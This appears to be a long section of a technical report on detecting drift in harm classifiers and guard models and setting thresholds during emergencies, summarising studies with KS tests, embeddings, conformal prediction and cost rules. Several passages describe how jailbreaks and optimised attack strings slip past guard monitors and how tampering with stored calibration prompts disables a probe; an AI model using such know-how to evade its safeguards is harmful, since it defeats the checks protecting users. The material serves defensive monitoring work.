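Classifiers normally go out of date slowly. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on one month of data from early 2023 to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get an assistant past its safety training. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. A monthly check would catch such a gradual decline, but in an emergency a similar change can happen within a day.

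*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways to detect changes in a machine-learning system's inputs. The best method ran old and new inputs through an already trained classifier and tested whether the two sets of outputs differed by more than chance would explain. Many current monitors use variations of this method.

### New words and topics

The easiest signal to measure is the share of words in today's posts that didn't occur in the training data or in last month's posts. A short script can compute it every hour for each language and list the words whose use is rising fastest. For the German newspaper comments that Justen and colleagues studied, such a list would have shown the surge of "Corona" in March 2020 long before anyone had relabelled the comments.

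Some new topics use only familiar words. An operator can find them by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so software can group them into clusters. After a leak at a chemical plant, questions about chlorine gas would form a cluster that was tiny or absent the day before, and someone could read twenty of those questions in a few minutes.

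These signals show that people are writing about something new, which also happens during a football tournament, but not that the classifier is wrong. A test in *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they also lose much of their value when an operator reduces them to one overall number. One monitor in the test compared how often short sequences of characters occurred in old and new comments. It raised an alarm when the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two sets of frequencies, which is 0 when they are identical, exceeded 0.30.

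Xin and colleagues then moved a classifier from ordinary toxic comments to DynaHate, a dataset of hate speech that people deliberately wrote to be hard for classifiers. The classifier caught only 71% of the hateful examples, but the distance reached just 0.28, too low to trigger the alarm. A lower threshold would have caught this change, but it would still be a poor way to find a single new slur, because one rare word hardly affects the overall frequencies. A list of words that are rising in frequency would work better for that, because it shows each word separately.

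### Comparing today's scores with last month's

A harm classifier already scores every item, so comparing scores takes almost no extra computation. The simplest method is to compare the share of items above the threshold. But scores can also shift without crossing the threshold, so monitors often use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test to compare whole distributions. A sliding-window version works as follows.

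1. The operator stores scores from a quiet period as a fixed reference. For any score *x*, F_ref(*x*) is the share of reference scores at or below *x*.
2. The monitor keeps the latest *w* scores, for example 100, and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives. F_w(*x*) is the share of these scores at or below *x*.
3. After each new score, the monitor finds the largest gap between the two curves, D = max |F_w(*x*) − F_ref(*x*)|. This is the KS statistic.
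4. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a set level.

Suppose 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.3, but only 65% of the latest 100 are. The gap at 0.3 is 0.25, so D is at least 0.25. Whether to raise an alarm depends on how large D gets by chance when nothing has changed. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of quiet traffic, recorded the largest D in each, and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those maxima.

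The size of the reference also affects how easily the monitor detects a change. In one of Leong's tests, the alarm level was 0.292 with a reference of 100 scores and 0.187 with a reference of 500, so a gap of 0.25 would trigger an alarm only with the larger reference. When 30% of the traffic had changed, the monitor raised an alarm in 4 of 10 streams with the smaller reference and in all 10 with the larger one.

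#### How fast the alarm came

Leong's main experiment covered four classifiers and five kinds of changed input, with 800 runs in total. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 changed ones. The changed prompts were:

- harmful prompts paraphrased by a language model
- prompts rewritten in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore
- harmful passages placed inside long harmless texts
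- jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts with a string of characters that software had optimised to fool a classifier.

The table gives the average number of changed prompts that arrived before the alarm. The last column gives the share of quiet 500-prompt streams that caused a false alarm.

| Classifier | Paraphrase | Singlish | Long text | Jailbreaks | Attack string | False alarms |
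|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 runs, and Leong counted 694 of these (86.8%) as valid detections. In the rest, the alarm came before the change, or the monitor also raised one on a matching stream without any change. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 scores and 45.6 with a window of 200. The delay also depended on the combination of classifier and type of change. Paraphrases, for example, were slow to detect with Llama Guard 3 but quick with DeBERTa, so an operator should calibrate the monitor separately for each classifier.

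These delays are short for a busy service, which receives 100 prompts in seconds. But the test was easy, because the reference prompts were all harmless and most of the changed ones were harmful. Even a perfectly accurate classifier's scores would have moved. The experiment therefore shows how fast the monitor detects a change in scores, not a fall in accuracy. The long texts were also an imperfect test, because the software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from two-thirds of the long ones.

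The test was also easy because all the traffic changed at once. In a real emergency, most posts may still be about other things. If a share *s* of the traffic changes and the rest stays the same, the true gap between the two curves can't be larger than *s*. With an alarm level of 0.187, a change that affects 5% of posts will normally go unnoticed. This fits a simulation in which Leong's monitor, with a window of 100, needed about 20% changed traffic to detect the change in at least 80% of streams.

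A company that monitors only its worldwide scores could therefore miss a war in a country that produces 1% of its posts. It should monitor each country, language and major topic separately, since the affected posts would make up a much larger share of the scores in some of these groups. Longer windows also help, because chance variation shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With 100 times as many scores in both the window and the reference, a monitor can detect a gap about a tenth as large.

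#### False alarms when harmless traffic changes

Leong measured a false-alarm rate of 2% on streams of 500 prompts. A service with a million requests a day handles 2,000 stretches of that length, so the same rate would mean about 40 false alarms a day. An operator needs to calibrate the alarm over the period it will run, such as a week.

The quiet traffic used for calibration also has to resemble real traffic. When Leong added conversations, code and creative writing to the harmless prompts, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. Creative writing caused most of the problem, since DeBERTa tended to give even harmless stories unusual scores. In an emergency, harmless traffic changes too, and an operator can't calibrate in advance on questions about a disease nobody has heard of. An alarm then correctly shows that the traffic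 has changed, but the classifier may still be handling it well.

The CUSUM method detects small, lasting changes by adding up slight deviations over time. In Leong's simulation, it took about 930 prompts to detect a change that affected only 4% of traffic. On mixed traffic, however, one run produced false alarms in every stream, while another run of the same experiment produced hardly any extra false alarms. Leong could not reconcile the two results, so operators should test CUSUM on their own traffic before relying on it.

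### Comparing embeddings

Two texts can get the same score for very different reasons, and their embeddings can show differences that are not visible in the score. Leong tested this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It adds the average similarity between pairs of texts in the old sample to the average for pairs in the new sample, then subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new texts. The result is close to zero if both samples come from the same kind of traffic.

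The MMD monitor detected the change in all 120 runs as soon as its window of 100 texts was full, which was the earliest it could. False alarms ranged from none of 30 quiet windows for ShieldGemma to 10% for Llama Guard 3. The monitor's usefulness is limited because it reacted equally fast to every kind of change, so it did not show which changes mattered.

Somebody has to read examples to learn what has changed. Rabanser and colleagues found it useful to train a second model to tell old inputs from new ones. The inputs it most confidently labels as new are the natural ones to read first. The second model also needs to be tested on examples it wasn't trained on. In one of Leong's controls, such a model told two halves of the same unchanged traffic apart with 94% accuracy on its training examples, but did no better than chance on others.

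#### Why automatic recovery often failed

The same weakness undermined the second half of Leong's system, which was supposed to keep the classifier reliable after an alarm without requiring new labels. It used conformal prediction, in which the classifier can answer with a set of labels. If the set contains both "harmful" and "harmless", or neither, the system abstains and a person can decide. The system uses stored examples with known labels to choose the sets so that the correct label falls inside the set 90% of the time.

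This 90% figure, called coverage, holds only while new traffic resembles the stored examples. After an alarm, Leong's system was therefore meant to give more weight to stored examples that looked like the new traffic. It trained a simple model to tell old embeddings from new ones and set the weights from that model's output. But each embedding contained between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and there were only a few hundred examples, so the model could separate old from new perfectly. Its output rated every stored example as unlike the new traffic, so they all received the same minimum weight, which had the same effect as not reweighting them.

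This happened with three of the four classifiers, for all three kinds of change that Leong tested. For Llama Guard 3, coverage on paraphrased harmful prompts fell from 89% to about 18%, and the recovery step raised it by only 1.5 percentage points. For DeBERTa, the step raised coverage on paraphrases from about 40% to 79%. The step produced no error message when it failed.

Leong partly fixed the fault by first compressing each embedding to 32 numbers, which raised coverage on the jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test the fix on other changes, and with 128 numbers the failure returned for both classifiers. The test was also unusual because every stored example was harmless and every new one was harmful. Even a perfect version of this method would help only with an input shift, because if a new rule changes the correct labels,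 reweighting the old labels can't correct them.

### Estimating errors without labels

A change in scores or embeddings doesn't show whether the classifier now blocks too much or too little. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, built a monitor that tries to tell the two apart. Because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm and a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless, they trained a separate small model, called a probe, for each verdict. Each probe reads the classifier's internal state and estimates the chance that the verdict is wrong. The monitor warns of missed harm when doubtful "safe" verdicts become more common, and of over-blocking when doubtful "unsafe" verdicts do.

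Sandoval and Topcu tested the monitor on Llama Guard 3 with ten categories of harm that they had kept out of the probes' training. Each test began with 2,000 ordinary items. Over the next 19,000, the share of items from the new category rose steadily from zero to 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs. The median alarm came when the share had reached 11.5%, about 7,300 items after the rise began. Roughly 420 of those items were from the new category.

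All of these alarms came from the "safe" side, which was correct because the new categories mainly caused missed harm. No natural category mainly caused over-blocking, so Sandoval and Topcu created two over-blocking tests from harmless items that the classifier had blocked. The monitor caught both in every run, always on the "unsafe" side. But a simple count of blocks would also have risen, because the classifier had blocked every added item.

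As a plain alarm, the method was hardly better than a KS test on the scores. The KS test also detected all 100 changes, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms on 90 quiet streams, where the new monitor raised 14. The probes' main advantage is that they indicate the direction of the error. They need access to the classifier's internal state, so a company that rents its guard model through an online service can't use them. Their estimates are also reliable only while the probes fit the traffic, which is the condition most likely to fail in an emergency.

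The follow-up labelling suggests that many alarms went off when the probes' performance had dropped only modestly. After each alarm, Sandoval and Topcu updated the probes with 300 new labels at a time. In 79 of 100 cases, this kept both kinds of error within five percentage points of their earlier levels. But the update improved recall in only 44 of those cases, and the median gain was 1.4 points, so the old probes had apparently been good enough in many of them.

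In five further tests, new categories arrived one after another, and after each repair the monitor treated the latest traffic as normal. In two of them, the last category raised no alarm, after earlier attacks had become a large part of the monitor's reference. In a war that lasts months, an operator who keeps updating the reference could therefore miss the next change, but never updating it will cause constant alarms. Running two monitors, one with a prewar reference and the other with a recent one, avoids this choice.

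### Appeals and user reports

Users' appeals against false blocks and reports of missed harm arrive more slowly, but they concern actual errors. The number of appeals is misleading because it grows with the number of removals, so the share of appeals that succeed is more informative. That share nearly doubled at YouTube in spring 2020. An operator can track it daily for each topic and language, whereas YouTube published quarterly totals.

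Reports are harder to interpret, because people also report posts they merely dislike. The fake video of Haifa drew far fewer reports per view than a political image that broke no rule. Appeals and reports can also be low because of how the platform handles them. In many of the cases that Human Rights Watch collected, Meta's appeal function was missing or broken, so any wrong removals would never have appeared in Meta's appeal figures. Operators who close reports automatically to save time during an emergency lose some of this evidence when they most need it.

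Assistants often have no appeal button, but their operators can count how many users rephrase a refused request or switch to another model, as pell did with the question about a hantavirus vaccine. Attackers rephrase too, so these counts are mainly useful for choosing which refusals to read.

### What fifty labels can settle

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless items, like the one in the first section's table. If *p* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-block rate, the share of items it flags is

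q = r × p + f × (1 − p).

With a base rate of 1%, the classifier flags 0.8% + 1.98% = 2.78% of all items. One morning, it flags 9.8%. The table shows two explanations that fit this figure equally well.

| | More harm | More false blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 1% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False-block rate | 2% | 9.1% |
| Share of items flagged | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Precision among flagged items | 82% | 8% |
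| Harmful items expected in 50 flags | 41 | 4 |

An operator cannot tell more harm from more false blocks by counting flagged items, because the count is the same in both cases. If there is more harm, the classifier is working as before and its precision has gone up. If there are more false blocks, about eleven in twelve flags are wrong and the operator should act immediately.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed an estimator that corresponds to the "more harm" explanation. It calculates the new base rate from the classifier's unlabelled outputs. With two categories, this means solving the equation above for *p*:

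p = (q − f) / (r − f) = (0.098 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 10%.

The operator needs *r* and *f* from earlier labelled data but no new labels. The method works even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, as long as it flags harmful and harmless items at different rates. But it depends on the assumption that only the base rate has changed, so that harmful items and harmless items each look as they did before. If harmless posts about a war now resemble threats, the formula still gives 10%, ten times the true figure. An operator who trusted this estimate might lower the threshold, as Meta did in October 2023, and block even more harmless posts.

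A reviewer can test the two explanations by labeling 50 randomly chosen flags. Finding about 41 harmful items supports the first, and finding about four supports the second. Ten labels would usually be enough to tell these extremes apart, but the base rate and the false-block rate may both have risen. If they have risen to 5% and 6.1%, the classifier also flags 9.8% of items, with a precision of 41%. The margin of error with 50 labels is then about plus or minus 14 percentage points, small enough to rule out both extremes. At one minute per item, the labeling takes less than an hour.

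How the operator picks and labels the 50 items matters more than adding a few extra. The operator must draw them at random, because many review queues put the worst-looking items first, and a sample from the top would overstate precision. The reviewers must know the language and apply the current rule. If the alarm came from one country, the sampled flags should come from that country too.

Labelling only the flagged items doesn't show how much harm the classifier misses. Suppose the base rate has risen to 16% and recall has fallen to 50%. The classifier would flag 9.7% of items with a precision of 83%, almost the same as in the "more harm" column, but it would miss half of the harm. Measuring the missed harm requires labelling a sample of the items that the classifier let through.

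### When the model has changed and the world has not

An alarm may come from an update to the assistant rather than from the emergency. Some guard models are probes that read the internal state of the assistant they protect. Updating the assistant changes that state, so the probe's scores can move even if users send the same prompts.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes on 16 pairs of publicly available models. They trained a probe on the older model in each pair, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and used the same probe and threshold on the newer model. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts it flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

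The false-block rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the first group. Most of these went from a raw language model to a version trained to follow instructions, which is a bigger change than a routine update. In the second group, where the models mostly followed instructions already, the rate at least doubled in two of nine comparisons. In another comparison from that group, Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, and the probe flagged far fewer harmless prompts, but the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%.

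AUROC, a common measure of classifier quality, would not have revealed any of this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it changed by less than 0.006 in every comparison. If all scores rise together, their order stays the same, so AUROC barely changes even when many harmless prompts cross the fixed threshold.

Shire and Kim's remedy was to rescore a fixed set of harmless prompts after each update and compare the average and spread of the scores with the old values. Across the layers of the first group of models, this check caught 92% of the cases in which the false-block rate had doubled or halved, and correctly passed 90% of the others. A KS test on the same scores caught even more of the doublings and halvings but passed only 54% of the other cases, because it reacts to any difference in the scores, even one far from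 the threshold.

Stored prompts also help tell the two kinds of drift apart. The prompts never change, so if their scores move, the model or its settings must have changed. If their scores stay the same while live scores move, the traffic has changed. An operator can run this check within minutes of an alarm, before asking anyone to label posts. Both changes can happen in the same week, since companies update their safeguards during emergencies.

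Setting a new threshold on the stored prompts brought the false-block rate back to about 1% in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried it. But because the stored prompts determine the threshold, attackers have a reason to tamper with them. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

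Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a much more severe failure in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They added small random changes to a toxicity classifier's input embeddings, equal to a rotation of about one degree. The AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had confidence above 0.8. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently, and Shire and Kim's results suggest that they do, since every real update they tested preserved the order of the scores. The simulation is still good evidence against using average confidence as an alarm.

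Guard models that reason before answering can fail in a simpler way, by using up the operator's output limit before they give a score. When Leong tested three such models with a limit of 16 tokens (word fragments), each returned no valid score in 100 attempts. OpenAI's o3 needed a limit of about 46 tokens to score half of a set of simple harmless prompts, and 117 to score half of the harmful prompts with attack strings attached. Software that replaces a missing score with a default value hides this failure, so operators should count empty answers separately and never treat them as "safe".

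### Harm that moves no score

When a new slur doesn't affect a classifier's scores, the flag rate and score distribution stay the same, so even the most sensitive KS test can't detect the slur.

In one such case, Xin and colleagues trained a classifier on earlier comments from news websites and applied it to comments from 2017. Harmful comments that the classifier missed rose from about 6.5% to 7.7% of all comments. Over the same period, the average score fell by 0.0007, the share of flagged comments fell by 0.11 percentage points, and the classifier's uncertainty hardly changed. The character-frequency monitor also stayed far below its alarm level.

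Two of Xin and colleagues' monitors did raise an alarm, one tracking attacks on people's identity and the other tracking missed harm directly. But both relied on labels that people had already given the comments. They suggest that a live system could use delayed reviews or disagreement between models instead, but they didn't test either, so their result mainly shows the limits of monitoring without labels.

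Deliberate evasion has the same effect. Leong collected 22 harmful prompts with attack strings that had fooled DeBERTa. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs because their scores looked like those of harmless prompts. A second classifier, Text-Moderation, helped because the attacker had optimised the strings against only DeBERTa. In a larger set of 49 prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe after an attack, Text-Moderation's score differed enough to raise an alarm for 46. A second classifier would help less with a new slur, since both classifiers may have learned from texts written before the slur existed.

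Operators of assistants can also detect jailbreaks by their effects. Piet and colleagues start with conversations in which a moderation tool flags the assistant's answer as harmful. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries. The system then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests that a small test model normally refuses. If the test model answers requests in at least five categories of harm, the system reports a jailbreak. Because this test doesn't depend on the jailbreak's wording, it can find attacks unlike any in the training data.

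The method based on effects missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A regularly retrained detector missed only 0.2% at the same false-alarm rate, but it also missed some new kinds of attack that the method based on effects found. That method depends on a moderation tool that recognises harmful answers, and platforms have no similar test for slurs or false rumours.

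A list of words that are rising in frequency takes the least work to produce, and it remains useful even with better monitors in place. A new word can appear on the list before any classifier can interpret it, and a speaker of the language can look it up within the hour. A rule shift, in which the correct label for the same text changes, is even harder to detect. If someone poisons the reservoir, the sentence "The tap water in the city is safe to drink" becomes dangerous, but its words, embedding and score stay the same, so only a person who knows about the poisoning will label it correctly.

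## Setting the threshold when errors have unequal costs

Monitoring and a few dozen labels can show that a classifier's errors have changed, but not what score should now trigger action. That threshold depends on how likely an item with a given score is to be harmful, which can be measured, and on how bad each kind of error is, which people have to judge. Both can change within a day during an emergency.

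### The cost rule

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a post a probability *p* of being harmful. If the platform blocks the post, there is a 1 − *p* chance that this is a false block, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FB, where C_FB is the cost of a false block. If the platform lets the post through, the expected cost is *p* × C_MH, where C_MH is the cost of a missed harm. Blocking is at least as cheap when

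(1 − p) × C_FB ≤ p × C_MH,

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FB / (C_FB + C_MH).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold in a slightly more general form that also covers the costs of correct decisions. If missing a harmful post is four times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. A platform that follows the rule will block many posts that are probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

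The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. If another model is nearly as good, both costs shrink, but the threshold changes only if their ratio does. The common argument against refusals by AI assistants, that people can get the same help from another model, therefore supports a higher threshold only if attackers can switch models more easily than honest users.

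An operator can easily count the same damage twice, once as a cost of missing a harmful post and again as a benefit of blocking it. In the example above, this would make a missed harm weigh eight times as much as a false block instead of four times, and the threshold would fall from 20% to 11%. To avoid this, Elkan recommends measuring every outcome from the same baseline. For a harmful post, the operator estimates how much worse things will be if the post stays up than if it comes down, and counts that difference once.

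The harm from an error can also differ from item to item. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. Similarly, allowing a false rumour and blocking a true warning both do more harm when the post would reach two million people than when it would reach twenty. A large audience is therefore a good reason to have a person check the post, but not in itself a reason to lower the threshold.

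### Reading a lowered threshold backwards

The rule also works in reverse. If an operator blocks everything at or above a threshold *t*, the implied ratio of C_FB to C_MH is *t* / (1 − *t*). The table shows this ratio for the thresholds at which Meta hid hostile Instagram comments before and after October 7, 2023.

| Threshold | Implied cost of a false block, compared with a missed harm |
|---|---|
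| 80% (normal) | 4 times as high |
| 40% (much of the Middle East) | two thirds as high |
| 25% (Palestinian territories) | one third as high |

On this reading, Meta would normally have left four hateful comments visible to avoid hiding one harmless comment. Within weeks, by the time of the second cut, the relative weight of the two errors had changed twelvefold.

Some evidence suggests that Meta changed how it weighed the errors. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by the Office of Senator Warren, described the first cut as one of Meta's "temporary risk response measures", which the company had also used in earlier wars and during the US Capitol riot in January 2021. A ready-made emergency setting seems to reflect a general preference for caution more than a calculation based on that week's comments. Meta told the Oversight Board that, for posts, it had put safety first.

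But a surge in hateful comments, like the one *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* describes, could justify a lower threshold even if Meta's values stayed the same.

#### What a new base rate does to an old score

A classifier's scores reflect the base rate in the data on which somebody trained or calibrated it. When the base rate rises, an item with the same score is more likely to be harmful than before. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the correction. It is simplest in odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, so that 80% becomes odds of 4 to 1. If π is the old base rate and π′ the new one,

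new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

Suppose the share of comments that are hateful rises from 1% to 5%. The odds that a randomly chosen comment is hateful rise from 1:99 to 1:19, a factor of 5.2, and every comment's odds rise by the same factor. A comment that used to score 43% had odds of 0.77:1. Its odds are now 4:1, which is a probability of 80%. The table gives the results for other scores and for a base rate of 10%.

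| Base rate now | Old score that now means 80% | What an old score of 40% now means | What an old score of 25% now means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (unchanged) | 80% | 40% | 25% |
| 5% | 43% | 78% | 63% |
| 10% | 27% | 88% | 79% |

Meta's cuts to 40% and 25% could therefore have kept almost the same certainty as before if hateful comments had risen to about 5% and 10% of all comments, respectively, in the places concerned. Meta has not published these base rates. The nearest public figure is the five- to tenfold increase in comments that Ynetnews reported. If that figure refers to hateful comments, and harmless ones stayed level, the threshold that kept the same certainty would be between 44% (for a fivefold increase) and 29% (for a tenfold increase). The 40% threshold is inside this range and the 25% threshold is just below it. If harmless comments doubled, the range becomes 62% to 44%, and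 both cuts went further than the surge could justify.

Both readings could also be partly right. If the ratio of hateful to harmless comments rose sixfold, a different view of the costs would have to explain the remaining factor of two in the twelvefold change. The public evidence isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

An operator can apply the correction by adjusting the scores or by moving the threshold, but not both, because that counts the change twice. With a new base rate of 10%, an operator who corrected the scores and also lowered the threshold to 27% would block comments whose original score was only about 3%.

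A new base rate can also change which classifier's errors do the least damage overall. Hu compared moderation models by adding up their errors, weighted by the base rate and the seriousness of each type of error. Suppose a missed harm is ten times as serious as a false block, and each model keeps the error rates Hu measured. At a base rate of 1%, the errors of OLMo-2-7B, which blocks little and misses a lot, are equivalent to 151 false blocks per 1,000 items, compared with 193 for Qwen2.5-32B. At 5%, OLMo's total rises to 364 and Qwen's to only 220. These figures use each model's default decisions on English test items, so an operator might get a similar improvement by moving OLMo's threshold instead of switching to Qwen.

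#### When the correction misleads

The correction is valid only if harmful and harmless items each look as they did before. Saerens and colleagues tested it on artificial data that met this condition by design, since they drew the training and test data from the same two classes. They trained a neural network on data in which the classes were equally common, then applied it to data in which one class made up only 10%. Correcting the outputs with the true base rate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%, and using a base rate estimated from the unlabelled data raised it nearly as much.

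A war breaks the condition, because some hateful comments contain new slurs that the classifier misses, and more of the harmless ones mention violence.

Suppose that of every 100 comments that used to score 40%, 40 were hateful, 6 were harmless comments about violence, and 54 were other harmless comments. During the war, the hateful ones increase sixfold to 240, the harmless ones about violence increase fiftyfold to 300, and the rest stay at 54. Now 240 of 594 are hateful, which is still about 40%. An operator who adjusted only for the sixfold rise in hateful comments would wrongly conclude that 80% of comments with this score were hateful.

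*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes a method for such cases. The method divides each class into hidden subclasses, such as harmless comments about violence, and uses unlabelled data to estimate how common each has become. It assumes that each subclass still looks the same and only its share has changed. It would therefore help in the example above, where every subclass existed before the war, but not with a slur that nobody had used before.

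### When thousands of harmless people ask

In an outbreak, the base rate of malicious requests on a topic can fall. Suppose a guard model gives 100 requests about a virus a score of 80%, and 80 of them are malicious. If an outbreak then increases the harmless requests fiftyfold while the malicious ones stay constant, there are 80 malicious requests and 1,000 harmless ones at that score. A request scored at 80% now has about a 7% chance of being malicious.

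To keep blocking only at 80% certainty or above, the developer would have to raise the threshold for this topic to 99.5%. If the developer considers a missed harm four times as bad as a false block, and therefore used to block at 20% or above, the equivalent threshold is now about 93%.

Raising the threshold lets more malicious requests through, even though no more are being sent. Blocking requests that score 80% would still stop 80 malicious ones, but it would now turn away 1,000 harmless people instead of 20. That is worth doing only if letting a malicious request through is at least 12.5 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. A developer who considers it 100 times as bad should keep blocking at this score during the outbreak, but should still raise the threshold from about 1% to 33%.

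The fiftyfold increase applies only to requests about the virus, so a developer who raised one threshold for all of biology would also loosen the classifier on topics where nothing had changed. The new harmless requests may also get lower scores than earlier ones. Residents who ask how long the virus survives on a door handle probably score lower than the scientists who used to ask about it. In that case, few of the new harmless requests would reach a score of 80%, and a request with that score would still have far more than a 7% chance of being harmful. The only reliable way to measure that chance is to label a sample of requests near the threshold.

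### Sending uncertain items to people

If the system can ask a person to review a decision, in addition to the two choices it has had so far, it minimizes expected cost by automating only those decisions whose expected cost is below the cost of a review. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces this rule to Chow, who published it in 1970.

Let a false block cost 1, a missed harm 4 and a review 0.2, and suppose for now that reviewers are always right. Letting an item through has an expected cost of 4*p*, which exceeds 0.2 when *p* is above 0.05. Blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, which exceeds 0.2 when *p* is below 0.8. The review band therefore runs from 0.05 to 0.8. The table shows how it narrows as the cost of review rises.

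| Cost of a review | Let through below | Send to a person | Block automatically from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 5% to 80% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 10% to 60% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 15% to 40% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 20% | nothing | 20% |

Review is worthwhile for some items only if it costs less than C_FB × C_MH / (C_FB + C_MH), which is 0.8 here. At that cost, the band shrinks to the cost rule's single threshold of 20%.

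The last column falls much faster than the first rises. When reviewers become scarce, a platform can therefore block far more content automatically without changing how it weighs the two errors. YouTube's removals in spring 2020 fit this pattern, although the company also said it had preferred to err on the side of taking videos down.

A shortage of reviewers could in principle explain Meta's thresholds too. In the table, Meta's normal threshold of 80% corresponds to a missed harm that costs four times as much as a false block, whereas simply working backwards from the threshold implied the opposite. If the cost of a review tripled, the threshold would fall to 40%, and at a review cost of 0.75 it would be 25%. Limited human review was part of Meta's explanation for lowering its thresholds for posts. The explanation is weaker for comments, because there is no public evidence that people reviewed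 comments just below the threshold.

#### A review costs more when the queue is long

In an emergency, the cost of a review depends on how many items the system sends. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) criticises the standard theory for assuming that a person answers at once and at a fixed cost. In Lykouris's model, every post the algorithm sends for review makes the queue longer, so the algorithm has to weigh the benefit of a human decision against the delay. The classifier also learns from reviews, so a long queue delays its learning.

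A harmful post that stays visible while it waits for review keeps doing damage. If the platform hides posts during review, an evacuation notice that waits six hours is in effect falsely blocked, even if the reviewer later approves it. An operator should therefore narrow the review band as the queue grows.

With a fixed number of reviewers, the order of the queue matters. At the costs above, reviewing an item with a 20% chance of harm avoids an expected cost of 0.8, which is the expected cost of either automatic decision. Reviewing an item at 80% avoids only 0.2, because blocking it would probably be right. Reviewers who start with the highest scores therefore spend most of their time confirming correct blocks. Severity matters too, so an uncertain post that might reveal a shelter's location should come before an uncertain insult.

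The calculation also changes if reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they misjudge one harmful item in ten and one harmless item in ten, perhaps because they don't know the dialect. The review band then shrinks from 5–80% to about 8–54%, and the platform should automatically block some items that it would have sent to better reviewers. Training reviewers in the dialect would therefore reduce automatic false blocks as well as reviewers' mistakes.

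Review helps only if the classifier is least confident where it is most often wrong. Hu tested this by assuming that people would decide the half of the items on which each model was least confident. The error rate on the remaining half fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, the error rate of a guard model that gives a label without reasoning fell further, from 17.2% to 5.5%. No large platform could review half of its posts, and both tests used familiar kinds of material. If a classifier is confidently wrong about a new slur, it will not send any of the posts containing that slur to a person.

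### Thresholds for scores that are not probabilities

All of these calculations assume that a score of 0.2 means a 20% chance of harm, but many classifiers' scores don't match the actual probabilities even outside emergencies. The best-calibrated guard model in *Safety Reconstructed* had an average gap of almost nine percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy, and some of the most accurate models had larger gaps. An error of nine points matters little at a threshold of 80%, but it makes a lower limit of 5% for the review band almost meaningless.

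Elkan discusses an older type of classifier whose scores are too extreme but usually in the right order. For such a classifier, the solution is to keep the cost threshold as a target and to look for the score that corresponds to it in practice. Suppose the target is 20%, and an operator labels 100 recent items in each of four score ranges, with these invented results:

| Score | Harmful items among 100 labelled |
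|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 6 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 23 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 41 |

The operator should block items that score about 0.7 or higher, because the share of harmful items passes 20% there. Blocking from 0.2 would stop many items of which fewer than 6% are harmful. With 100 labels per range, the 23% estimate has a margin of error of about eight points, so the right threshold could be somewhat above or below 0.7. This method corrects for both miscalibration and a changed base rate because the labels come from current traffic.

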